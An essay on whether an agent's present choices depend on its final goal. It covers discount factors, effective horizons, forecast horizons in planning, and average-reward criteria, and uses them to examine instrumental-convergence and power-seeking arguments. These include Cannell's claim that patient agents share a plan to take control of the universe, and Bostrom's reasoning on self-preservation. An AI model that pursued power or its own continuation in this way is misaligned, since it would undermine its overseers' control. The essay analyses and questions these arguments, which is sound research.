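# Do Present Subgoals Depend on the Final Goal? Discounting, Equal Weighting and the Naming of Far Futures

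## The question, and three meanings of independence from a goal

A *final goal* (or terminal goal) is something an agent values for its own sake. A *subgoal* (or instrumental goal) is something the agent pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. If a student's final goal is to practise medicine, filling in university application forms is a subgoal. An agent here is anything that chooses actions based on a goal, such as a person, a firm, a planning ministry or a computer program.

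The subgoal comes first, since the student fills in the forms years before seeing a patient. A student who hoped to become a lawyer would fill in much the same forms, which raises the question of how much of a present choice depends on the final goal behind it. Economists face this question when they ask how much a country should save for future people whose wants nobody knows. People who work on AI safety face it because they want to predict, or to specify, what a capable AI system does before anyone has settled what it should ultimately value.

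One answer is that patient agents all choose alike. Jacob Cannell wrote in a comment on the forum post *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* that "all agents with a discount factor of 1 are in some sense indistinguishable". The discount factor sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones, and at 1 they count as much as earlier ones. Cannell's reason is that these agents share the same best instrumental plan, which is to take control of the universe. The comment defends Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, which proposes AI that increases other people's power to act.

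If Cannell is right, a planner who looks far enough ahead could know what to do this year without specifying a final goal. But the claim is hard to judge until we define what a discount factor of 1 means, when two plans count as the same, and which agents the word "all" covers.

### Rewards, discounting and the value function

Much of the mathematics here uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the agent is in a *state*, a description of its situation that includes everything relevant to what can happen next. It takes an *action*, and the world moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. A *reward function* represents the final goal by assigning a number to each state, or to each action in a state. A chess program might earn 1 for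 a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. It earns nothing for capturing a queen because that is only a subgoal, and a program rewarded for captures might collect pieces and lose the game.

Rewards arrive at different times, so the agent needs a way to add them up. The usual one is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₖ is the reward k steps from now and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 0.35 as much as the same reward now. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for discounting: if γ is below 1 and the rewards stay within fixed bounds, the total is finite even when the task never ends.

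With discount factor γ, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Researchers also use this figure as the agent's *effective horizon*, the number of future steps it takes into account. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) presents this as a rule of thumb. It is only approximate, since with γ = 0.99 the first 100 steps carry about 63 percent of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon exactly, as the number of steps after which no more than a chosen share of the total weight remains. If that share is one percent, the horizon is 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and 459 steps for γ = 0.99.

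When γ is near 1, small differences in it change the horizon a great deal. Values of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 give horizons of about 33, 50 and 100 steps. For this reason, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses the horizon rather than γ to predict when a learning agent will move from one policy to another.

When the discount factor is exactly 1, the horizon is infinite and the sum of rewards usually can't be used to compare options. A reward of 1 per step forever and a reward of 2 per step forever both total infinity, although anyone would prefer the second. An agent that counts all dates equally therefore needs another criterion, such as the average reward per step or a comparison of running totals. Cannell's comment describes what happens as the discount factor approaches 1, but its conclusion is about agents whose discount factor is 1.

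The *value function*, V, gives the best total reward obtainable from each state, given a reward function and a discount factor. An agent that knows V can choose by comparing, for each action, the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. The distant future affects the present choice only through that second term, and only differences between actions matter. If a change of goal raises the value of every possible next state by 5 units, the agent's choice stays the same.

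Changing the discount factor alone can change the best choice, even when the rewards stay the same. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with a fork in which the right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The discounted total for that branch is 50γ − 50γ², which is zero at γ = 0, rises to 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and falls back to zero at γ = 1. The best policy takes the left branch when γ is very small or very large, and the right branch in between.

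### What a goal values, and which dates it concerns

Suppose one agent wants as many paperclips as possible this year, and another wants as many as possible in the year 3000. Their goals have the same content, paperclips, but different dates. A third agent wants as many trees as possible in the year 3000, so its goal has the same date as the second agent's but different content from both. Content and date are separate parts of a goal, and a choice may depend on one but not the other.

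As an extreme case, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares in the normal way about his future pleasures and pains, except that he is wholly indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. He would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the example to argue that an agent can be very good at reasoning from means to ends whatever its ends are. The example also shows that the dates in a goal can vary freely while its content stays the same.

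Even the most familiar subgoals depend on when the final goal applies. Bostrom argues that many different final goals would each give an agent a reason to stay in existence, but he assumes that the goal extends some way into the future. An agent that cares only about the next five minutes has no such reason to exist after that.

The discount factor only partly determines how much a distant date affects an agent's choices, because it shrinks that date's influence only relative to nearer ones. At γ = 0.99 per year, a reward in the year 3000 has less than 1/17,000 of the weight of the same reward today. An agent with other rewards to collect in the meantime would almost ignore it, but an agent with no other source of reward would devote everything to it, because even a tiny weight decides every choice when nothing competes with it.

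One can split the sum G at some date T into a near part, r₀ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_{T−1}, and a far part containing everything later. "The final goal makes no difference to the present choice" could then mean that changing the far part makes no difference, that changing the near part makes none, or both. One of these claims may be true while another is false. Cannell offers the shared plan only as an approximation to the long-term component of what people value, and concedes that it may get the short-term component wrong.

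### Three meanings of independence

Suppose the present state, the discount factor and the class of possible goals are fixed. For each goal g in the class, V(g) is the best total obtainable from the present state, and Q(g, a) is the best total obtainable if the agent's first action is a. The difference V(g) − Q(g, a) is the *regret* of starting with a when g is the true goal. An action is best for g when its regret is zero.

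*Unanimity* holds when a single action is best for every goal in the class. *Majority* holds when a single action is best for most of the goals, which presupposes some way of counting or weighting them. *Low regret* holds when some action a is close to optimal whichever goal is the true one, so that V(g) − Q(g, a) stays below some small number for every g. Unanimity implies both majority and low regret, but neither of those implies either of the other two conditions.

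A courier at a fork has a parcel for one of ten towns. The courier can go north or south and cannot turn back. Delivery to each town is one possible final goal, worth 1 if achieved and 0 otherwise. Every town is ten days away by the right road, and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per day.

In the first version, nine of the towns lie along the north road and one along the south road, with no way to cross between them. North is best for nine of the ten goals, so majority holds. Unanimity fails because south is best for the tenth. Low regret also fails, since a courier who goes north with a parcel for the southern town never delivers it and loses everything.

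Now suppose there are five towns on each road, and a path between the roads that adds one day to the journey. Each road is best for half of the goals, so neither has a majority. But taking the wrong road adds only a day. The delivery is then worth 0.99¹¹ instead of 0.99¹⁰, a loss of one percent, so it matters little which road the courier takes first. A less patient courier, with γ = 0.9, would lose ten percent by the same detour.

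The two weaker meanings, majority and regret, are useful to different people. Someone predicting which way a courier will go without having seen the address can use majority, and will be right nine times out of ten on the first map. A dispatcher deciding whether to send the courier off before reading the address should look at regret, and on the first map would do better to wait.

Regret depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by 1,000 leaves its choices unchanged but makes every regret a thousand times larger. Regret can therefore be called low only once the goals are on a common scale, for instance with all rewards between 0 and 1. Even then, the length of the future matters. With that range, the most an agent can collect is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99, so a loss of 5 is half of the maximum in the first case and a twentieth in the second.

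"Most" also needs care, because authors use different thresholds. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) considers an agent with randomly generated goals and distinguishes three grades of convergence. In the weak grade, the agent is at least as likely to choose the favoured option as the alternative. In the strict grade it is more likely to, and in the absolute grade it does so with probability 1. Only the absolute grade comes close to unanimity. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow) uses a lower threshold, counting an act from a menu of n as convergent if its probability exceeds 1/n. An act on a menu of ten could pass with a probability of 15 percent, though the agent would most likely do something else.

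All three meanings concern actions. A looser claim, often given the same name, is that a subgoal is worth having for many goals, but this does not show that the same action is best for many goals. Money would help with most people's goals, but as Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, it does not follow that they would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, since they have other goals that the robbery would damage. Gallow similarly argues that being a billionaire would be useful, but trying to become one is a poor use of most people's time.

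Two agents can also share a subgoal in name and still act differently on it. Yudkowsky, in *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, describes an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and so tries to get matter under its control. Its full subgoal is to control matter in a way that does not prevent turning it into paperclips, and the same condition applies to every step below it, from exploring space to building probes. An agent that wanted forests would have a different condition. By the time a planner is working out how to lay rails for a cart of titanium, it can mostly forget what the titanium is for, provided it has ruled out ways of laying rails that would wreck the larger plan. So the final goal may have a large effect on which methods are ruled out, even if it has very little effect on the next movement of a lever.

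### Why the class of goals has to come first

None of this works for "every possible goal". Gallow observes that if two actions differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. So whenever a choice makes any difference to what happens, no option is best for every conceivable goal. This applies to self-preservation, since an agent might want only to die. It also applies to gathering resources, which would delay an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible.

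Goals that reward inaction cause the most trouble. Suppose all ten of the courier's towns are on the north road, so going north is best for every goal. Now suppose the courier can also stay at the fork, and an eleventh goal rewards each day spent there. Adding this goal breaks unanimity and may also rule out low regret, because leaving forfeits the entire reward under the eleventh goal. Almost any claim that all agents will do a certain thing has a counterexample of this kind, because an agent can always value not doing it.

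A goal that values all outcomes equally is the other extreme. Every action is optimal under it and has zero regret, so it can never break unanimity, but it gives an agent no reason to do anything. Tarsney assigns such goals probability zero, reasoning that a system with no preference among outcomes effectively has no final goals. Tarsney's only other requirements are that the random process rule out no region of possible goals in advance and that it treat outcomes alike, so that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged.

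Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose work on power-seeking is the main target of Thorstad's paper, also count goals by swapping. They take a reward function, swap the values it assigns to different states, and ask which action most of the resulting functions favour. The courier's original ten goals form such a set, since swapping two towns turns any one goal into any other. In Thorstad's example, an agent can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms. Shutdown is worth 3, the best states in the left room are worth 2, and the best in the right room are worth 1, so the agent shuts itself down. It would go left if the 3 were swapped with one of the 2s, and right if the 3 were swapped with one of the 1s in the right room.

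Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Counting rearrangements helps to predict real agents only if their goals are distributed roughly as the count assumes, which depends on how the agents got their goals. Gallow accepts as a fair concern that an AI trained for some task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things it might have wanted, but sets this aside to see what follows if goals are drawn at random.

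## How discounting removes distant dates from the choice

Counting goals is unnecessary when they all agree about the next N steps, though they may disagree about what comes later. The larger N is, the less that later disagreement can matter now to an agent that discounts.

### A limit on the influence of the far future

Let g and h be two goals that assign the same rewards for the first N steps. After that, their rewards differ by at most Δ at each step. Whatever the agent does, its discounted totals under the two goals can differ by no more than

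γᴺΔ + γᴺ⁺¹Δ + γᴺ⁺²Δ + … = γᴺΔ/(1−γ).

This amount, B, also limits the difference between Q(g, a) and Q(h, a), the best totals available after starting with action a. If the best plan after a earns 50 under g, the same plan earns at least 50 − B under h, so the best plan under h earns at least that much too. The same argument works with g and h swapped.

Switching from g to h can therefore lower the leading action's value by at most B and raise any other action's value by at most B. An action that leads every other by more than 2B under g is therefore also best under h. The factor of 2 is necessary because both changes can happen at once. Suppose that after step N the leading action earns 1 per step under g and 0 under h, while another action earns 0 under g and 1 under h. Switching then reduces the lead by the full 2B.

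With Δ = 1, γ = 0.95 and N = 100, the lead has to exceed about 0.24, which is small compared with the discounted total of 20 that an agent could collect by earning 1 at every step. If γ is 0.99 instead, the lead has to exceed about 73. An agent earning 1 per step collects a discounted total of only 63 over the first 100 steps, so near rewards alone can't produce the required lead. If the goals agree for 1,000 steps rather than 100, a lead of about 0.009 is enough.

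To settle a choice, the goals therefore have to agree for much longer than one effective horizon. If the lead is 1, they have to agree for 72 steps at γ = 0.95 (where the effective horizon is 20 steps), 528 steps at γ = 0.99 (100 steps) and 7,598 steps at γ = 0.999 (1,000 steps).

The same reasoning applies to a planner who has specified only the near part of a goal. Suppose every later reward lies between 0 and Δ, and the planner picks the action with the highest total over the first N steps. The later rewards can give another action an advantage of at most B, so the regret is at most B whichever goal is the true one. If the chosen action leads by more than B over the first N steps, it is best for every goal in the class. In the previous section's terms, discounting always gives low regret here once N is large enough, and it gives unanimity when one action leads by more than B on near rewards.

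The argument assumes that Δ stays fixed. If more is at stake later, perhaps because a population or an economy grows, that growth offsets some or all of the discounting. With γ = 0.99, a gap between goals that grows by 1 percent per step fades only as fast as a constant gap would with γ = 0.9999, so after 1,000 steps of agreement, 90 percent of the possible disagreement would remain. If the gap grows by 2 percent per step, the sum is infinite, and it stays infinite after any number of steps of agreement.

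Discounting makes the choice depend less on a goal's rewards at distant dates and more on its rewards at near ones. A change of 1 in the immediate reward shifts the comparison by 1 at any γ, and when γ is low, later rewards can do little to offset it. This is nearly the reverse of Cannell's claim about patient agents, since the bound shows that agents with the same near goals become alike as γ falls.

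### Two fruit-pickers and a tool

The bound does not help with goals that differ from the first step onward. A high γ can sometimes help with those goals when a low γ can't.

An apple-lover and a banana-lover live beside an orchard. Each can start picking their preferred fruit at once, at 1 unit per step, for a total discounted value of 1/(1−γ). Or each can spend 10 steps building a tool, collecting nothing, and then pick 2 units per step of either fruit, for a total of 2γ¹⁰/(1−γ). Building is better when 2γ¹⁰ exceeds 1, which requires γ above about 0.933, or an effective horizon of more than about 15 steps. At γ = 0.9, picking at once is worth 10 and building is worth about 7. At γ = 0.99, picking at once is worth 100 and building is worth about 181.

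Below the threshold, one agent walks to the apple trees and the other to the banana plants. Above it, both spend 10 steps building the tool, and an observer could not tell them apart until the eleventh step, when the tool is ready. So the goal still determines what each agent eventually does, and patience only delays when the difference becomes visible.

The patient agents want different near rewards, but they agree because both give those rewards up for a tool that serves both of their later aims. A third agent that wanted apples for the first 10 steps and bananas ever after would build the tool too. Here the part of a goal that concerns near dates does not affect the choice, whereas in the previous case the part that concerns distant dates had no effect.

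The longer a tool takes to build, the more patient the agents have to be. If it takes 100 steps, the threshold rises to about 0.993, so an agent with γ = 0.99 would build the 10-step tool but not the 100-step one. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. So no γ below 1 guarantees that agents will invest in every useful tool.

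Now suppose that no general tool is possible. An apple-picker doubles the apple harvest and does nothing for bananas, and a banana-picker does the reverse. Each agent builds the picker for its own fruit if γ is above the threshold, and picks that fruit by hand if γ is below it. The best first action therefore depends on the goal at every γ.

A more patient agent loses a smaller share of the best total when it makes a mistake, provided the mistake is reversible. A banana-lover who builds the apple-picker by accident can build the right tool in another 10 steps, losing about 10 percent of the best total at γ = 0.99 and 1 percent at γ = 0.999. But if there is only enough wood for one tool, the banana-lover has to pick by hand from then on and loses half the best total, however patient it is.

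### Decision horizons and forecast horizons

Factory managers have to schedule this month's production without knowing the orders of ten years from now. Operations research, the mathematical study of such decisions, has addressed this problem since at least the 1950s. In *Production Planning Over Time* (1955), Modigliani and Hohn worked out the cheapest way to meet known requirements in each of several future periods, and used the solution to study how far ahead a producer needs to look. *Forecast, solution, and rolling horizons in operations management problems* (2002) classifies more than 200 papers on such questions.

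*How long is long enough?* (Prat, Lusby and colleagues, 2024) defines the main terms for a company that stores electricity, charging when prices are low and selling when they are high. The *decision horizon* is the period the company commits to, say the next 24 hours. The *planning horizon* is the longer period it plans for, say 48 hours. The company carries out the first 24 hours of the plan, then moves the window forward and calculates again. The planning horizon is a *forecast horizon* if the committed decisions would remain optimal whatever prices came after hour 48, in which case the company doesn't need to forecast any further.

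In *Conditions for the Existence of Planning Horizons*, Bean and Smith (1984) considered discounted problems with a finite number of options at each decision and costs that grow no faster than some exponential. They proved that some finite version of such a problem has a first decision that is also optimal for the infinite problem. This is weaker than a forecast horizon, because it may take an infinite forecast to find the right finite version. In *Solution and Forecast Horizons for Infinite Horizon Nonhomogeneous Markov Decision Processes*, Cheevaprawatdomrong, Schochetman and colleagues (2005) call this a *solution horizon*. They note that a forecast horizon also exists if the infinite problem has a unique optimal solution.

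The tail bound shows why it matters whether the best first action is unique. If one first action is strictly better than the others, 2B eventually falls below its lead, because 2B shrinks towards zero as N grows. From then on, nothing in the remaining future can reverse the decision. If two actions tie for best, the lead is zero and 2B never falls below it.

In the orchard, the tie occurs at the threshold, where γ is about 0.933. Suppose changes after step N could alter the rewards by up to 1 per step. At γ = 0.95, the bound guarantees that building the general tool is best if the forecast covers 46 steps. The same guarantee requires 53 steps at γ = 0.94 and nearly 80 at γ = 0.934. At the threshold, no finite forecast is enough, because a small change in the harvest a million steps away would break the tie.

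But exact ties are rare. Bean and Smith proved that, if the optimal strategy eventually repeats in a cycle, it is unique for almost all interest rates. Any change in γ also breaks the tie in the orchard.

Cheevaprawatdomrong and colleagues describe a tie between selling an asset and keeping it. In each period the owner receives an offer of 1 or 2, and either accepts it or pays a holding cost to wait for the next one. Suppose the two offers are equally likely, the holding cost is 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.8. Refusing an offer of 1 costs 0.2 now and brings an expected 1.5 next period, which is worth 1.2 today. The net value is exactly 1, the same as accepting. If the holding cost will fall slightly a thousand periods from now, refusing becomes very slightly better today. To know whether accepting is optimal, the owner would need to forecast all future holding costs.

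Ties prevent unanimity, but they are not a problem for an owner who would settle for low regret, meaning a choice nearly as good as the best. Accepting in this example loses almost nothing, because the distant change that makes it wrong has so little weight. *Identifying forecast horizons in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes* (1989) gives a formula for how long a horizon must be to guarantee a result within any chosen distance of the best.

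Planners often choose the horizon without checking that it is long enough. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews computer models that plan national energy systems decades ahead. It adapts an example from Bean and Smith with two investments starting in 2010. The cost of one rises steadily, while the cost of the other swings above and below it. Without discounting, the cheaper investment keeps switching, however late the modeller sets the end year. At a discount rate of 3 percent per year (a γ of about 0.97), the answer stops changing once the end year is later than about 2027, so a forecast of 17 years is enough.

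Real energy models include power stations and dams that last for decades, and ordinary discount rates may still give a lot of weight to the years after a model ends. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues put the 2010 value of a €1,000 cost in 2050 at €671 with a discount rate of 1 percent, €142 at 5 percent and €22 at 10 percent. If costs were the same every year forever, the years from 2050 onwards would have 67, 14 and 2 percent of the total weight at those three rates.

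A model that stops in 2050 assigns no value to anything after that date unless the modeller corrects for it. Assigning no value is an assumption about the far part of the goal, and it favours equipment that is cheap to build and expensive to run, such as gas turbines, over wind, solar and hydropower. Common corrections, such as crediting a plant for its remaining years of service, reduce this bias but don't remove it. Only 15 of the 181 studies that Ruiz Manuel and colleagues examined in detail reported running the model beyond the target year.

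A forecast horizon can exist without discounting. Prat and colleagues, who don't discount, solve the storage problem twice, once requiring the store to end as empty as possible and once as full as possible. If both solutions leave the same amount of energy in the store at the end of the first day, no later prices can matter to that day's decisions. If the solutions differ, the planning horizon is too short. The store's limits can stop later prices from affecting the first day, as γ does elsewhere, because a full battery can't hold more however profitable next week will be. Prat and colleagues also show that some storage problems have no forecast horizon. Dutta's *On Specifying the Parameters of a Development Plan* (1991) reviews related theorems about national growth plans, in which early investment can be insensitive to the capital the plan must leave at its end.

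### When the discounting isn't exponential

The tail bound depends on the weights γᵗ, which shrink by the same proportion at every step. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence from psychology, economics and neuroscience suggesting that humans and animals instead discount *hyperbolically*, giving a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+kt) for some positive k.

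With k = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum is infinite no matter how many terms one removes from the front. The first 1,000 steps carry a total weight of about 7.5, and the steps from there to the millionth carry another 6.9. With γ = 0.99, everything after the first 1,000 steps carries about 0.004. So for a hyperbolic discounter B is infinite at every N, and two goals that agree for a million years can still make different actions best today if they differ permanently afterwards.

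Infinite totals leave the agent unable to rank many plans, as they do under equal weighting. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) handles this by considering only environments in which expected rewards shrink fast enough. It also suggests a steeper discount, 1/(1+kt)^β with β greater than 1, which has a finite sum. The weight of the far future then shrinks toward zero, but it may shrink very slowly. With k = 1 and β = 1.1, two plans must agree for about a thousand times as many steps to halve the weight of the tail, compared with 69 more steps under geometric discounting with γ = 0.99.

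Hyperbolic discounting also makes agents change their minds. Lattimore and Hutter report that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. With k = 0.2 per day, the $110 is initially worth about $15.30 and the $100 about $14.30, so the agent prefers the $110. Thirty days later, the $100 is worth its full amount and the $110 is worth about $91.70, so the agent prefers the $100. An exponential discounter never reverses its preference, because the ratio between the weights of two consecutive days is always γ.

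Exponential discounting is the only kind that keeps an agent's plans consistent over time if the agent restarts the same list of weights each day. If the weights are d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on, today the agent gives the next three days the weights d₁, d₂ and d₃, and tomorrow it will give those same days d₀, d₁ and d₂. For the two lists to rank every set of rewards alike, one must be a multiple of the other, so d₁/d₀ = d₂/d₁ = d₃/d₂, which makes the weights exponential. Lattimore and Hutter attribute the result to Strotz (1955) and extend it to agents whose discounting changes with age. Other patterns can be consistent if the weights are tied to calendar dates instead of restarting each day. For example, an agent that cares about everything up to 2050 and nothing later will keep to its plan.

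Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that always cares about only the next two steps. It can collect a single reward now or wait, and the reward rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. At every step it prefers to wait one more step, so it ends up with nothing. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would wait twice and take the 3/4. The difference between a fixed end date and a moving window matters to anyone who gives an AI system a short horizon as a safety measure.

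A foreseen change of mind can affect the first choice too. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) uses the example of an agent that wants to buy a gym membership and then exercise, but would rather go home once it has the membership. Suppose k = 1, the membership costs 0.5 today, the effort of the workout counts as −10 tomorrow, and the benefit counts as 18 the day after. Today the whole plan is worth −0.5 − 5 + 6 = 0.5, so it looks worth starting. Tomorrow the workout will be worth −10 + 9 = −1, and the agent will skip it. An agent that foresees this won't buy the membership, or will look for a way to commit itself to exercising.

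Such an agent can't evaluate an action by assuming that the best continuation will follow, and this undermines the tail bound even when the weights have a finite sum. If the benefit were 20 instead of 18, the agent would be indifferent tomorrow between exercising and going home, and a tiny reward in the far future could change what it chooses. That would change today's value of buying the membership from −0.5 to about 1.17. A distant reward with almost no weight of its own can therefore greatly change the value of an action today by changing a later choice.

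*Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting* (Krusell and Smith, 2000) models a person deciding how much to save as a series of selves playing a game, each choosing in anticipation of what later selves will do. The answer is well defined if the game has a last period, but if it goes on forever, the model doesn't rule out that two identical people in the same situation will save different amounts. In that case, even a complete statement of the goal, with every date and weight specified, doesn't determine what the person should do now.

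## What changes when all times count equally

An agent that gives every date the same weight avoids these changes of mind, because it will weigh the remaining dates tomorrow as it does today. But it can't use infinite totals to rank its plans, and some totals never converge. For example, if its rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0.

Some problems have a finite total even when all times count equally. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the case of an agent that can reach its goal with certainty, after which nothing more happens. For example, a driver who loses one point per minute until reaching home can compare routes by adding up the points lost on each.

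A planner can also add up rewards to a chosen end date. In the late 1600s Vauban, a minister of Louis XIV, did this for replanting French forests, which start to produce after almost 100 years and reach full production after 200. He assumed that society would last at least 200 years, summed the costs and benefits without discounting, and concluded that only the government and the church could take on such a project (Khan and Stinchcombe 2014, *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle*). But if nobody knows the end date, and different end dates favour different plans, the planner needs a criterion that doesn't require one.

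### Average reward, overtaking and Blackwell optimality

The *average reward* of a plan is the limit of

(r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1})/T

as T grows. An agent that earns 2 at every step has an average of 2. The limit doesn't always exist. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives the example of a reward of 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, where the average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds.

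Under the *overtaking* criterion, plan A is better than plan B if A's running total eventually moves ahead of B's by some fixed margin and stays at least that far ahead. A weaker version, *catching up*, requires only that any shortfall in A's total shrinks to zero over time.

*Blackwell optimality* keeps discounting but requires a single policy to be best at every γ from some threshold up to 1. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, credit the idea to Blackwell (1962), who proved that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) adds that when γ is high enough, every policy that is best at that γ is also Blackwell optimal.

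In the orchard, all three criteria favour spending 10 steps building the general tool. Building gives a long-run average of 2 units per step, and picking by hand gives 1. The hand-picker is 10 units ahead when the tool is ready, but the builder catches up at step 20 and leads from then on. Building is also best at every γ above about 0.933.

Dewanto and Gallagher set out a formula that links average reward to discounting. When γ is near 1, a policy's discounted total is approximately

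g/(1−γ) + h,

where g is the average reward and h measures the head start or delay compared with earning g from the first step. Picking by hand has g = 1 and h = 0. Building has g = 2 and h = −20, because the builder misses 2 units in each of 10 steps. At γ = 0.99 the formula values building at 180, and the exact figure is about 181. As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit and the second stays fixed. Any difference in average reward therefore outweighs any head start in the end, and the head start matters only between policies with equal averages.

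The criteria don't always agree. Suppose plan A gives rewards of 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, while plan B gives 1 first and then A's rewards one step late. The plan with the higher running total changes at every step, so neither overtakes the other. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, notes that an overtaking-optimal policy need not exist, and examines criteria that average out such swings. A and B tie under one of these, average overtaking, but B has the higher discounted total at every γ below 1, by about 0.005 at γ = 0.99.

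*Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) describes a sharper conflict, in which two first actions give an agent the same chance of eventually reaching its target. One action is better under overtaking, but the other has the higher discounted payoff at every γ close to 1. So two agents with the same goal and unlimited patience can choose different first actions because they define patience differently.

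### Why the average leaves the present choice open

Suppose an agent earns nothing for a million steps and 2 per step from then on. Its average after T steps is 2 − 2,000,000/T, which approaches 2. The average would still approach 2 if the agent first idled for a billion steps. An apple-lover who cares only about the long-run average therefore does equally well by building the tool today or after a century of doing nothing.

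Khan and Stinchcombe call a planner *patient* if it is indifferent between two streams of benefits that differ at only finitely many dates. If a goal is split at a date T into a near part and a far part, changing only the near part makes no difference to such a planner, however late T is. Under average reward, two goals that agree for a million years and differ from then on can have completely different best policies. Discounting has nearly the opposite effect, because it limits the influence of the far part.

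If an agent can still achieve the best long-run average whatever it does now, every action is optimal for every goal. Unanimity then holds for every action, so it doesn't help predict what an agent will do. The apple-lover might build the tool, sleep, or pick bananas for a hundred years. Cannell's patient agents share a plan to take control of the universe, but an agent that cares only about its long-run average has no reason to start on that plan this year rather than next.

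Overtaking and Blackwell optimality break many of these ties, but they can make the first step depend on the final goal again. Suppose two equally long paths lead to the place where the agents build their tool. An apple lies on the left path and a banana on the right, and each agent can take only one path. The long-run average is 2 either way. Under overtaking, the apple-lover goes left because its total then stays one unit higher forever than if it had gone right, and the banana-lover goes right for the same reason. They also choose different paths at every γ close to 1, so more patience does not make their first steps agree, even though either would lose only one piece of fruit by taking the other path.

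Dewanto and Gallagher warn that if γ is too close to 1, a program with limited numerical precision may miss such small differences and end up with a policy that has the best average but makes poor choices along the way. They recommend a γ above the Blackwell threshold but not too close to 1, and note that the threshold is hard to determine.

### What a reversible mistake can cost

A discounted total may be large only because the horizon is long, so it helps to multiply it by 1−γ, where γ is the discount factor. On this *normalised* scale, earning 1 at every step is worth 1 for any γ, and the value of a fixed policy approaches its average reward as γ approaches 1.

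Let s and s′ be two states, each of which the agent can reach from the other in one step with certainty. Suppose all rewards lie between b and c. An agent in s can move to s′ and then follow the best plan from there. It earns at least b on the way, so

V(s) ≥ b + γV(s′).

Rearranging gives V(s′) − V(s) ≤ (1−γ)V(s′) − b. Since no plan can do better than earning c at every step, V(s′) is at most c/(1−γ), and the right-hand side is at most c − b. The same argument works with s and s′ swapped. Multiplying by 1−γ shows that the normalised values of the two states differ by at most

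(c−b)(1−γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1, this is 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999.

Because the proof depends only on the range of the goal's rewards, it also covers goals that reward inaction, such as the one that rewarded the courier for each day spent at the fork. If the courier can return the next day, it loses at most one day's reward by leaving, plus the small effect of the delay on later rewards. If getting back takes k steps, the same reasoning gives a limit of (c−b)(1−γᵏ). For k = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, that is about 0.096 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999. A patient agent therefore has low regret for a class of goals, provided it can undo its mistakes.

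The loss before normalising can still be as large as c − b, and it does not shrink. Normalising also makes any single reward small. If a parcel is worth 1 on delivery and the courier takes a road that means it never arrives, the normalised loss is at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The bound is informative mainly for goals that give rewards repeatedly.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove the same bound for power. They define a state's power as the best normalised value obtainable from it, averaged over a range of reward functions and excluding the initial reward for being in that state. If two states can each reach the other in one step, their power differs by at most (c−b)(1−γ). A very patient agent therefore gains little power by moving between states it can always return to.

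Irreversible choices can keep their full weight when all times count equally. If the banana-lover uses up the only wood on an apple-picker, the normalised loss is γ¹⁰, which grows with patience, from 0.90 at γ = 0.99 to 0.99 at γ = 0.999. Avoiding that mistake requires knowing the goal, but some irreversible choices can be judged without it, such as burning the wood, which would be a mistake for both agents. Other irreversible acts, such as eating one particular apple, don't affect the long-run average.

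Turner and colleagues give a small example in which rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A dead end has power 1/2, and a state that lets the agent choose between two places to stay has power 2/3. The gap of 1/6 is the same at every γ. This gap is an average over goals, so an agent that values the dead end most would lose nothing by going there. Turner and colleagues use theorems about counting reward functions to answer the separate question of whether most goals favour the state with more options.

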